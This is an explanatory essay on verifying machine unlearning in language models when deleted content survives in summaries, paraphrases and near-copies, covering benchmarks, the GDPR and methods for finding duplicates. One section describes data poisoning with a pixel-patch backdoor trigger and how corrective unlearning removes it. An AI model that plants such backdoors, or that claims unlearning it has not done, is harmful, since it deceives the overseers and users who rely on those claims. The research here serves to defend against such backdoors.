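# Verifying machine unlearning when removed content survives in summaries and paraphrases

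## What unlearning is and what there is to verify

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the effect of particular training data from a trained machine-learning model. Researchers and policymakers took it up from about 2016, when the European Union adopted a right for people to have their personal data erased. Removing an example's effect from a model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because a model is a large array of numbers, called weights or parameters, and each training example has slightly changed many of them. Language models generate text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. As these models have spread, people have come to hope that unlearning can remove not only personal data but also copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone do serious harm.

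Suppose a woman writes a blog post that mentions her epilepsy, and a company scrapes it along with billions of other pages and trains a language model on them. She asks the company to delete the post, and it does. But the corpus still contains a local news item that summarised the post and two forum posts in which strangers mention her diagnosis. The blog post is the original, meaning a document that the removal request names. The news item and forum posts are derivatives, meaning documents that carry the original's content without copying its sentences.

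### Retraining and its substitutes

The forget set is the training texts, or the facts, that a model is asked to unlearn. The retain set is the training data whose effect should stay. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, gives the usual formal definition. D is the whole training set, D_f is the forget set, D_r is the rest of D, and A is the training procedure. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so A(D) is a distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model w′ follows the distribution that retraining would give: w′ ~ A(D_r). Two correctly done retraining runs can therefore end in different weights, so a mismatch in weights does not by itself prove that a claim of unlearning is false.

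The most direct way to meet this definition is to retrain from scratch on D_r. SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) takes less compute. It splits the corpus into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines them, so deleting a document requires retraining only the model for its shard. The developer must have built the model that way from the start, which Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge rarely practical for large language models. With both methods, the guarantee covers only the documents listed for removal. If the blog post is in D_f and the news item is in D_r, a model can satisfy the definition and still name the woman's illness.

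Approximate unlearning changes a trained model's weights to imitate retraining, without retraining it. Four such methods recur in the experiments on language models.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The loss, −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t), is large when the model gives low probability to each token x_t given the tokens before it. Lizzo and Heck describe gradient ascent as unstable at scale and prone to damaging unrelated abilities.

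*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method (NPO) that treats the forget texts as answers to avoid and compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning. The training updates weaken as the model's probability for those texts falls below the copy's, which slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) so that its internal activations on forget-set text become random. The later layers then have little information for producing an answer.

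A task vector is the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning on some material, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. Subtracting τ from the weights weakens what that fine-tuning taught. For unlearning, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting task vector from the original model's weights.

### Three claims to verify

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate two aims that now go by the same name: removing the effect of training data from a model, and suppressing content in its outputs. Most methods for generative models, they argue, do the latter. Whether suppressed content can return is a further matter, so a verifier might have to confirm any of these:

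- The influence claim: these documents no longer influence the model.
- The content claim: the model no longer supplies the content.
- The recovery claim: nobody can bring the content back cheaply.

In the epilepsy case, the influence claim can hold while the content claim fails. If the company retrains without the blog post, the new model still learns the diagnosis from the news item. If the company instead keeps the old weights and filters out any answer that pairs her name with an illness, users no longer get the diagnosis, but the post influences the weights as much as before.

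The content claim can also be true when the recovery claim is false. After gradient ascent, the model may answer that it has no information about her, yet a short round of fine-tuning may restore the diagnosis. "Cheaply" needs to be defined as an amount of text, computing time or money, and that amount depends on who has the weights. A company that serves its model only through a website can refuse to let outsiders fine-tune it. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model or run it without the filter.

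The recovery claim also does not imply the influence claim. An aggressive method might make the diagnosis hard to recover but leave other things the model learned from the post, such as the name of her town.

The boundary of the content claim is unclear. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without a person's data that still infers her health status from what it learned about similar people and a few details in the user's prompt. In that case, there may be no document about her left to remove. A test that the model passes only if it never produces the right answer would count lucky guesses as failures, so the fair comparison is with a model retrained without any version of the content, which also guesses.

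Xue and colleagues point to evidence that a model can pass one verification test and fail another, and they warn that a provider could publish only the favorable results. We should expect some disagreement between tests if they check different claims.

### What privacy, copyright and safety requests call for

*The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the goals of unlearning into two levels. Data-level unlearning leaves the model as it would be if the named documents had never been in its training data. Knowledge-level unlearning makes the model unable to supply the content, whichever documents it came from. The paper matches privacy requests with the data level, and copyright and safety requests with the knowledge level.

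Removing a whole subject suits safety purposes, because someone worried about hazardous knowledge does not care which web page taught it. But it is hard to decide where the subject ends. Bogen and colleagues observe that dangerous conclusions can follow from ordinary school science, and removing all of that would be far too much.

The match is less clear for privacy, where the remedy depends on what the woman objects to. If she objects that the company used her post without consent, deleting the post and retraining may be all she is owed, and Bogen and colleagues accept that what the model later infers about her may not matter then. If she objects that strangers can learn of her epilepsy by asking a chatbot about her, data-level unlearning does not help her while the forum posts remain.

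Copyright falls between the levels. American law protects expression but not facts or ideas, so a historian can object to output that tracks her prose but has no claim over the dates in it. Unlearning everything in her book would remove more than copyright requires, but unlearning only her exact sentences would remove too little, because courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to the original. No formula settles that question, as Bogen and colleagues note, so copyright compliance can't be tested automatically at either level.

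*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually narrow a knowledge-level request about a whole entity, such as a person or a book, to a request about texts by assembling a set of samples related to that entity. The unlearning method is not applied to anything missing from the set, and if developers test with the same set, they won't detect what it left out.

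### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the European right to erasure. It entitles people to require a controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, to erase "personal data concerning him or her" without undue delay. The grounds include withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. The wording covers data about the person in any document, so on its face it applies to the news item and the forum posts in the company's corpus as well as the blog post.

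A controller that has made the data public must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants any "copy or replication" erased, but Article 17 does not specify whether a paraphrase is a replication. The right to erasure also does not apply where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. This exception may well protect the newspaper, but it is unclear from the text whether it also protects a company that trained a model on the newspaper's article.

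Researchers often assume that Article 17 applies to trained models as well as datasets, but Bogen and colleagues call this very much open to debate. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, issued official guidance in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or accidentally, must both be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

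That test depends on what comes out of the model, whichever document it was learned from. So a company that deleted the blog post and retrained would still fail it if the model had learned her diagnosis from the forum posts. The Board also treats a model's resistance to well-known attacks as evidence about those attacks only. Where a company has processed data unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase the part of the dataset concerned. If that is not possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that is proportionate. In judging proportionality, they may consider remedies open to the company, such as retraining. The opinion lists techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training among possible safeguards, but it sets no standard for when they have worked.

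The EDPB leaves much unresolved for the woman in the example. It expressly excluded the special rules for sensitive data, including health data, from its analysis. It leaves anonymity to case-by-case assessment and does not say how far a developer must search for other people's texts that repeat the information named in a request. Suppression without deletion has some precedent. In a 2019 ruling that Bogen and colleagues recount, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide results from searches made in member states but did not require it to erase the underlying data. Hiding results this way corresponds to the content claim for one channel of access.

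### Scores and test beds

Answer accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Blind guessing scores 25 percent on multiple-choice questions with four options, so a developer hopes accuracy will fall to about that level after unlearning.

Many studies score free-text answers with ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order but with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is "She was diagnosed with epilepsy in 2015", the correct answer "Doctors found that she has epilepsy" shares two of the seven words and scores 0.29. The wrong answer "She was diagnosed with asthma in 2015" shares six and scores 0.86. Because the score measures wording, a low value after unlearning is weak evidence that the content is gone.

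Gradient ascent raises the model's loss, which measures how improbable a given text is under the model. According to Jia and colleagues, the unlearned model's loss on the forget set should be close to that of a model trained without that set, so the goal is not to raise it as far as possible. Loss on the blog post's exact sentences may rise while the model still easily predicts the same fact in someone else's words.

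TOFU is the most common test bed for such scores, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the de facto one for language models. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs, and the task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the fine-tuning data is the only source of facts about them. The dataset is also small enough that experimenters can fine-tune a comparison model on the retain set alone, which is impractical for a full-size corpus.

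Maini and colleagues added a truth ratio to address the weakness of scoring exact wording. GPT-4 rewords the correct answer and writes five false ones in the same form. The ratio is the average probability that the model gives to the false answers, divided by the probability it gives to the reworded true one, each adjusted for length. A value well below 1 means that the model still gives the true answer a higher probability. Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retain-only model using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. *Negative Preference Optimization* takes a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. That threshold is lenient for the smallest task, which has only 40 questions about two authors, because a test on 40 numbers misses many real differences.

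TOFU represents the case of a private person who appears in a single article. Its designers carefully excluded every other source, so it has no equivalent of the news item or the forum posts. A good score on TOFU therefore applies only to cases where the removed content has no derivatives, such as summaries or paraphrases.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber-security risks. Developers compare a model's accuracy on it before and after unlearning. The knowledge it tests came from unlisted documents across the training corpus, so a low score is evidence about the content claim but provides little evidence about the influence claim. Bogen and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions cannot measure what a model would work out in open conversation, where a user can supply the missing facts.

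Unlike TOFU's content, the Harry Potter story appears across the web in reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction, and nobody has a full list of them. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget the books. They trained a second model further on the text, used it to find the tokens most specific to the books, replaced distinctive expressions with generic ones, and fine-tuned the original model on the substitutes. Maini and colleagues report that later work found some of the information remained, and they doubt that forgetting means much for a subject that so many documents describe.

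## Why deleting the originals can leave the content in the model

Researchers usually judge an approximate unlearning method by how closely its result matches a model trained from scratch on the retain set. For example, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' accuracy on the forget set and treats a smaller difference as better. But if the retain set contains derivatives of the removed content, the retrained model has learned the content from them, so a close match to that model is not evidence of forgetting.

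### Two comparison models

A developer makes the model retrained without the originals by training from scratch on everything except the named documents, which leaves their summaries and paraphrases in the training data. For the model retrained without any version, the developer also removes all known derivatives.

In an invented example, a developer writes 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about a text that someone wants removed. A model retrained without the originals answers 90 percent correctly, because reviews and summaries still in its training data cover most of the text. A model retrained without any version of the text answers 25 percent correctly, the rate of blind guessing.

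| Model under test (invented numbers) | Correct answers | Points from the model retrained without the originals | Points from the model retrained without any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unchanged | 92% | 2 | 67 |
| After a method that changes almost nothing | 91% | 1 | 66 |
| After a method that removes the content | 25% | 65 | 0 |

When the comparison is the model retrained without the originals, leaving the original model untouched appears to be nearly perfect unlearning. The two models' scores are 92 and 90 percent, and with 100 questions the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a statistical test would not distinguish them. The method that removes the content appears to fail because its score is 65 points away from the retrained model's. The ranking reverses if the developer uses the other comparison model.

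TOFU, a test bed of invented authors, contains no derivatives, so the retain-only model fills both comparison roles. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a reference that does not contain the forget-set knowledge. It can still produce target answers by guessing. For example, one question is about the profession of an invented author's father, who is a civil engineer. A model that never saw this author's profile will name a plausible profession, and occasionally the right one. The retain-only model has also trained on 180 other profiles that GPT-4 wrote in the same way, which may improve its guesses.

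Kim and colleagues count an answer as a leak if GPT-4o judges that it contains information nobody could infer from the question alone, so a lucky guess counts as a leak. Their method checks each draft answer and rewrites it if it reveals a target fact. On indirectly worded questions, it cuts leakage by 69.2 percent relative to the original model. Some of the remaining 30.8 percent may be guesses that a model trained only on the retained data would also make. A leakage rate is therefore hard to interpret without that model's rate on the same questions.

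### Near-copies in the training set

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, built four datasets to test what happens when near-copies of a deleted example stay in the training set. Three contain 500 images each from the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). Each has three target images, five altered copies of each target and 482 other images. To make a copy, the researchers divided the target into blocks of two by two pixels and randomly blacked out 30 percent of the blocks for the digits, 10 percent for the clothing and 5 percent for CIFAR-10.

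The fourth dataset has 5,000 question-answer pairs. Xu and colleagues took 50 target pairs from a public alignment dataset, had a language model rephrase each one 100 times, and kept 50 usable paraphrases per target. The other 2,450 pairs are unrelated to the targets.

For the images, they used a reconstruction attack, which recovers approximate training images from a model's weights. They picked the recovered image closest to the target and scored the resemblance with SSIM, a measure of image similarity. Retraining without the target sharply reduced the resemblance when the training set held no altered copies, but when copies were present, the recovered image still looked much like the target. Fine-tuning the model on wrong labels for the target, which needs less computation than retraining, also left the target recoverable.

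The retrained model never saw the target, so the attack most likely recovered one of the copies. A CIFAR-10 copy with 5 percent of its blocks blacked out is nearly the same picture. The experiment therefore confirms that the content survives in the copies but does not show that the deleted file left a trace of its own, although the distinction may not matter to the person in the picture.

Xu and colleagues then removed similar images along with the target and retrained again, which approximates retraining without any version of it. The more similar images they removed, the less the recovered image resembled the target, and it differed markedly once they had removed all five. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was only 0.5 percent lower than when they removed the target alone.

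Retraining a language model takes more compute, so the researchers tested eight approximate unlearning methods on the text dataset. These were variants of gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and fine-tuning on random answers, applied to small open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. After unlearning a target question-answer pair, they asked the model the questions from the pair's 50 paraphrases and averaged the ROUGE scores of the answers. In nearly all cases the average fell but stayed above its level before the model was trained on the dataset. The exception was a method that left a 1-billion-parameter Llama model unable to answer such questions properly.

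Those scores have two possible causes. The paraphrases in the training set may have kept the content in the model, or the method may have suppressed one wording without affecting others. A side experiment suggests that the second cause explains at least part of the effect. Xu and colleagues trained models on the targets without their paraphrases, unlearned the targets, and then asked the paraphrased questions. The scores again stayed above the starting level. Xu and colleagues attribute this to similar examples remaining in the training data, but the training data in this experiment contained none.

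Answers to the target questions themselves provide a more informative comparison. After unlearning, models trained on the paraphrases usually answered these questions better than models that were not. A few methods did not fit this pattern on one model, OPT-1.3B, which the paper attributes to the methods' limited effectiveness. This is reasonable evidence that derivatives make approximate unlearning less effective. The paper's conclusion about retraining is based only on the experiments with image models, which used a few hundred pictures and copies made by blacking out pixels.

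### What "influence" means

Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They define the influence of an example x on a model M as the mutual information I(x; M), which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a target x_i and a similar example x_j, they write

I(x_j; M) = I(x_j; M | x_i) + I(x_j; x_i; M).

The information that an example x_j gives about the model M, written I(x_j; M), is the sum of two terms. The first, I(x_j; M | x_i), is the information x_j gives about the model to someone who already knows another example, x_i. The second is called the interaction information, and the paper assumes it is positive because the two examples are similar. I(x_j; M | x_i) is then less than I(x_j; M), so the two examples' influences overlap. The paper concludes that deleting x_i alone leaves some of its influence in the model through x_j.

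The conclusion follows directly from the assumption that the interaction information is positive, since subtracting a positive number always gives a smaller one. Similarity does not guarantee this assumption, because interaction information can be negative even when two examples are similar. Let x_i be a fair coin flip, and let x_j be a copy of it with a 10 percent chance of error. Suppose the model M records only whether the two agree. By itself, x_j gives no information about M, so I(x_j; M) = 0. But someone who knows x_i can work out M exactly from x_j, and I(x_j; M | x_i) is about 0.47 bits. The interaction information is therefore about −0.47 bits.

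That model is artificial. In a more natural case, two documents state the same fact and the model stores it. If the fact carries one bit of information, then I(x_j; M) = 1 and I(x_j; M | x_i) = 0, so the interaction information is 1 and the inequality holds. The argument reasonably describes how redundant documents behave, but it does not prove that any particular corpus behaves that way or quantify the overlap.

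It also does not establish the paper's suggestion that retraining violates the definition of unlearning, because retraining on D_r satisfies the formal definition by construction. In the epilepsy example, suppose someone replaced the woman's blog post with an unrelated one and kept the rest of the corpus fixed. Retraining without whichever post was there would give the same distribution of models, so the woman's post has no causal influence on the retrained model. Mutual information measures association, and by that measure the retrained model still carries information about the post, because it learned from a news item with the same content. The influence claim is about causal influence, and association is closer to what the content claim is about.

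Even the causal sense is open to argument. The reporter wrote the news item because the post existed, so a model trained as if the post had never been *written* would not have been trained on the news item either. Data-level unlearning doesn't address that question because it concerns only the training data.

### Facts with several wordings

The number of ways a fact is worded in the training data also affects how hard it is to remove when the developer knows about the fact and targets it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on the same facts, presenting each fact in either a single text or three paraphrases. They used two datasets about invented people. Eval-DU+ has 862 family and biographical facts about 100 people, with a forget set of 100 facts. TOFU+ extends TOFU and has a forget set of 40 question-answer pairs. The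 models were Llama2-7B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and the main unlearning methods were gradient ascent and task vectors.

They measured knowledge as the average probability that the model gives to the correct completion of a wording it has never seen. They ran each method at increasing strengths and recorded the score on the forget facts and on the retain facts, each divided by its starting value. The trade-off score, Norm-AUC, is the area under the curve of retain score plotted against forget score. A score of 0.5 means wanted and unwanted knowledge disappear at the same rate. A method that removed every forget fact before damaging any retain fact would score 1.

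The table gives the results for gradient ascent with one unlearning text per fact.

| How the training data presented the facts | Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Llama2-7B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three paraphrases for forget facts only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three paraphrases for retain facts only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Three paraphrases for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
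| Mixed passages, forget facts scattered among them | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Mixed passages, whole passages to forget | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Mixed passages with one sentence per fact, forget facts scattered | 0.61 | 0.57 | not run |

Paraphrasing only the forget facts made unlearning harder, and paraphrasing only the retain facts generally made it easier. When every fact had three paraphrases, the trade-off improved overall, perhaps because varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way. A few results were ties, and one went slightly the other way. On Qwen3-4B, task vectors scored 0.67 with paraphrased forget facts and 0.66 with single texts.

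Wu and colleagues did not separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of repetition. A fact with three paraphrases appeared three times as often in training, because the number of passes over the data stayed the same. Repeating one text three times as a control would show how much the different wordings matter.

The benefit of paraphrasing everything also depends partly on the measure. Llama2-7B's average probability on Eval-DU+ starts at 0.47 after training on single texts and 0.68 after training on paraphrases, and Norm-AUC divides out this difference. The researchers also recorded how much retain knowledge was left once the forget score dropped to 0.1. By that measure, paraphrasing everything helped in three of the four settings for this model and dataset, but with gradient ascent and one unlearning text the figure fell from 0.16 to 0.15.

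If the pattern holds for full-size corpora, a private fact that appears in two or three documents among well-covered public facts should be relatively easy to remove, while a novel with thousands of reviews would be much harder. Testing unlearning methods on data that states each fact once would then overstate how well they work on the novel. Wu and colleagues studied only fine-tuned models, so this is a guess about pretraining.

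The last three rows of the table concern passages that mix several facts. In Eval-DU+, each passage collects the facts about one person. When the facts to forget were scattered among such passages, gradient ascent scored about 0.5, meaning it erased the facts to keep about as fast as the facts to forget. Llama2-7B on TOFU+ scored 0.58 with gradient ascent but about 0.5 with task vectors. The researchers suggest that the model links all the facts in a passage to the person's name, which makes them hard to separate. Unlearning whole passages worked better, and so did giving each fact its own sentence.

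News items usually mix content that should be removed with content that should stay. The one about the blog post might mention the woman's job, her charity work and her epilepsy in the same sentence. A developer who tries to unlearn only the diagnosis could also damage the model's output about her job and charity work, so a poor result would not necessarily mean the algorithm was bad.

### When a developer finds only some of the affected data

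Wu and colleagues gave each method a complete list of the facts to remove, but a developer working with a web corpus may know of only a few of the relevant documents. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied a version of this problem in which someone has manipulated part of the training data and the developer can identify only some of the manipulated examples. Corrective unlearning is the task of using those examples to remove the effect of all the manipulated data. Retraining without the identified examples is no longer the gold standard, because the rest of the manipulated data stays in the training set.

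In one test, researchers added a small patch of white pixels to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and labelled all 500 as the same class. A model trained on this data assigns that class to any image with the patch. They then retrained the model without the manipulated images that the developer had identified. Retraining brought no improvement until the developer had identified 80 percent of them. The remaining 100 or so, 0.2 percent of the training set, were enough for the model to learn the association again.

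In a second test, the researchers swapped the labels on half the cat pictures and half the dog pictures. This time, retraining improved the model steadily as the developer identified more of the mislabelled pictures. Because the two tests gave different curves, the share of documents removed is a poor guide to the share of the effect removed. Deleting 70 percent of the texts about a diagnosis may not make the model 70 percent less likely to reveal it.

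Some methods can work when only some of the examples to be removed have been identified. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter much more to the identified examples than to the rest of the data. It removed the effect of the white patch when the developer had found only 10 percent of the manipulated images, but accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images fell by about 9 percentage points. It did not reduce the effect of the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that the patch depended on a few weights with extreme values, whereas the label confusion did not.

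Newatia and colleagues later reported an advance with a method called RELOAD. At the end of training, it saves the gradient of the loss on the full training set. Subtracting the gradient on the retain set then leaves the gradient for the forget set. RELOAD takes one gradient step to raise the loss on the forget set, resets the weights it rates as most specific to that set, and fine-tunes on the retained data. On CIFAR-10 with 100 manipulated images, it restored high accuracy when only ten of those images had been identified.

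These results are encouraging, but derivatives are a harder case. Goel and colleagues assume that the identified examples are a random sample of the affected data. The originals in a removal request are not a random sample of all versions. A blog post differs in style and length from a news item, and a novel differs even more from a review of it. The manipulated images also share one visible pattern, and each has a correct label that the model can return to, whereas a model that has forgotten a woman's diagnosis has no such answer.

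### Different corpora behind the same model

The originals and the trained model may not contain enough information to determine the right result of unlearning. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove this for simple learners in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. They study forget-only unlearning, in which the method receives the trained model and the forget set but no retained data or training records. Plain gradient ascent on the forget set is one such method.

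Their simplest example is a learner that takes points on a line, each labeled positive or negative, and returns the position of the leftmost positive point. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 3 and 4, and another has them at 3 and 90. Both give the same model, 3. Deleting the point at 3 and retraining gives 4 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same input in both cases, the model 3 and the deleted point 3, so it can't return the correct model for both.

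The general theorem covers any k datasets that produce the same model but well-separated retrained models after the same deletion. Let ε be the largest permitted Rényi divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) between the unlearned model's distribution and the retrained model's. The unlearning method has a single output distribution for all k datasets, so it must put some probability near each of the k correct results, and these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If the method barely changes an already retrained model when there is nothing to delete, ε must therefore be at least about log k. The bound also has a second part, which grows without limit as the change to the already retrained model shrinks.

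A learner could avoid the problem by storing more about its training data, and Radić and colleagues calculate how much more. For example, with 1,000 training points on a line with a million positions, the ordinary model holds about 10 bits of information about its data in the distribution of datasets they construct, but it would need about 1,000 bits to support exact deletion of up to 100 points.

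The same difficulty arises with derivatives. Suppose one corpus contains only the blog post, another also contains the news item and the forum posts, and models trained on each can state the diagnosis equally reliably. If the company deletes the post and retrains, only the second corpus still produces a model that can state the diagnosis. Access to only the original model and the post isn't enough to determine which result an unlearning method should imitate. An auditor with the same access can't tell whether a score of 90 percent after deletion is correct or a sign that the company did nothing.

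Two real language models trained on different corpora would not be identical, but a version of the theorem covers models that are close. The paper gives bounds for thresholds, medians, support vector machines and a few other classical learners, but not for modern neural networks. Large models also memorise much that a threshold learner discards, and it is not known whether an unlearning method could use that information. The result does not apply to a developer who can consult the retained data.

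### When the data-level reply is enough

A natural reply is that data-level unlearning was never meant to guarantee that the model no longer knows the removed content. On this view, the 90 percent score in the invented example is the correct result, and lowering it to 25 percent would remove knowledge the model legitimately learned from other people's writing.

The reply is sufficient if the complaint is only about the use of the documents, such as the woman's objection that she never consented, and the developer has actually retrained without them. Goel and colleagues similarly treat retraining on the remaining data as the right target for privacy requests, because the user specifies the data to delete. It is no longer the right target when the effect itself must be removed and nobody has a full list of its causes.

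Exact reposts make it harder to defend limiting a deletion request to the documents it names. If someone copied a whole blog post to another site, the copy is formally a different document and belongs to the retain set unless the request names it. But few people would accept that a company had stopped using the post while it trained on the repost.

The reply fails when the content itself is the problem, as with hazardous knowledge and under the European Data Protection Board's test of anonymity. A company that tells the public its model "no longer knows" something is claiming that the content is gone from the model, regardless of what the company did to the training data.

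The reply is also weak support for a company that used an approximate method instead of retraining. If the untouched model scores 92 percent and the model retrained without the originals scores 90, a score of 91 from the company's model does not show that the documents have lost their influence, because the questions can't separate the two cases. To test this by questioning the model, the company would need to ask about details that only the originals contain, such as the name of a pet that the news item and the forum posts left out. An untouched model might answer those questions well, while a retrained one could only guess.

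To test whether the content is gone, the developer should compare the unlearned model with one retrained without any version of that content. This comparison is only as reliable as the developer's list of summaries, paraphrases and other derivatives. Suppose the developer in the invented example overlooks a long plot summary, and the retrained model scores 70 percent as a result. An unlearned model that also scores 70 percent would pass with most of the content still in it. The developer therefore has to search the corpus for remaining versions before retraining.

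## Finding paraphrases, summaries and derivatives in the training corpus

In the epilepsy example, the search has to find one news item and two forum posts among billions of pages. Exact matching and MinHash compare wording and need little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. Embeddings and language-model judges compare meaning, but need much more compute.

### Comparing wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. For exact matching, the developer cuts the original into n-grams and looks each one up in the corpus, usually through an index called a suffix array. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that developers have used overlap thresholds of 50 characters for GPT-4 and 8 tokens for Llama 3. Exact matching finds reposts and quotations, even one quoted sentence in a long article. It misses any rewording that breaks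 up the runs, and a smaller n also matches stock phrases. Even if the search finds nothing, the model may still reproduce the text word for word, as that paper's title indicates.

Jaccard similarity allows for partial overlap. It is the number of n-grams that two texts share, divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together: J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Suppose the blog post contains this sentence:

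"After a week in hospital I learned in March 2015 that I have epilepsy."

It has 12 three-word runs. The news item reports the same facts in 11 runs:

"Her epilepsy diagnosis came in March 2015, following seven days on a ward."

The first sentence and the news item share only the run "in March 2015", so J = 1/22, or about 0.05. If a different blogger had written the first sentence with "asthma" in place of "epilepsy", the two versions would share 11 of 13 runs, and J would be about 0.85. A developer who removes everything that scores above 0.8 would delete the asthma sentence and keep the news item.

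MinHash estimates J without comparing the full sets of n-grams. A hash function assigns each n-gram a pseudo-random number, and the program stores only the smallest number for each text. Each of the 22 n-grams in the example is equally likely to have the smallest number, and only one of them is in both texts, so the two stored numbers match with probability 1/22. The program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the share of matches as its estimate of J. It then groups texts that have some matching stored numbers, which avoids comparing every pair.

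Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, ran MinHash with a threshold of 0.7 on a collection of factual claims. It caught near-copies but missed paraphrases, so they compared embeddings as well. MinHash also works poorly when documents differ greatly in length. A 3,000-word article that quotes all of a 200-word post has a low Jaccard similarity to it, so the developer needs to split documents into passages first.

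### Comparing meaning

An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The developer embeds every passage in the corpus once and ranks them by similarity to the original. This can find a paraphrase that shares no phrases with the original, but it also brings up many passages that are merely about the same subject.

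A language model can then judge whether two texts are duplicates. It receives both texts and a definition of what counts as a duplicate, and it returns a verdict with a reason. Each pair requires a separate call, so the model normally checks only the top-ranked pairs.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, combined the two on the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They embedded a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. This took two days on eight H100 processors, or roughly 380 processor-hours. Nearly all of the text came from the pretraining sample, so embedding the full corpus would take roughly a hundred times as long. A large developer could afford this and reuse the vectors for later requests.

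### Rewordings of test questions in the Olmo data

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for test questions that had leaked into the training data in different wording. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one test question asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list. The test set's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while a training example does the same job with a recursive function, and the two programs share little text.

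Researchers searched five training datasets for duplicates of programming problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and CodeForces, a set of harder competition problems. For each problem and dataset, they gave a Gemini model up to 100 candidates from the 0.1 percent of passages most similar to the problem. A stronger Gemini model checked the pairs that the first one flagged.

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9 percent of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure would have been 28.4 percent if they had considered only the closest match for each problem.

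Olmo's developers had already tried to remove test questions from the data, a step called decontamination. The researchers applied several published procedures to the duplicate pairs they had confirmed and counted how many each would have removed.

| Procedure | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: matching 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: matching 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
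| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Even exact copies had gone undetected. One of Olmo's fine-tuning datasets contained at least 49.5 percent of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test on which the developers reported a score. They have since corrected this.

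The counts are lower bounds, as the paper states, because the researchers searched only a hundredth of the pretraining data and looked only at the top of each ranking. On human-labelled pairs, the judge also missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces duplicates in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and 16.5 percent of such duplicates in MBPP.

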